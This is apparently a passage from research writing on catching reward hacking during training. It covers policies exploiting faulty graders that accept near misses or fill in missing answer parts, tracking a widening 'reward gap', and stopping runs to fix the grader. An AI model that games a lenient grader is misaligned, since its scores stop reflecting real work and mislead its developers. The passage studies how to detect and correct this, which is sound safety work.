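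After stopping, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, correct the grader, and use exposure to decide which errors to fix first. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) warns that adding a few trusted labels to many faulty ones generally fails to remove the bias and may reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues had more success alternating between the faulty grader and a perfect checker, but that requires trusted rewards for whole training steps.

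Researchers have measured the reward gap for numerical tolerances and for rubric graders that fill in missing parts of an answer, but none of these studies used it to stop and correct a training run. A direct test would be to train policies with a grader that accepts near misses, stop some runs when the reward gap widens, correct the tolerance, resume training, and compare the final accuracy of these runs with that of uninterrupted ones.
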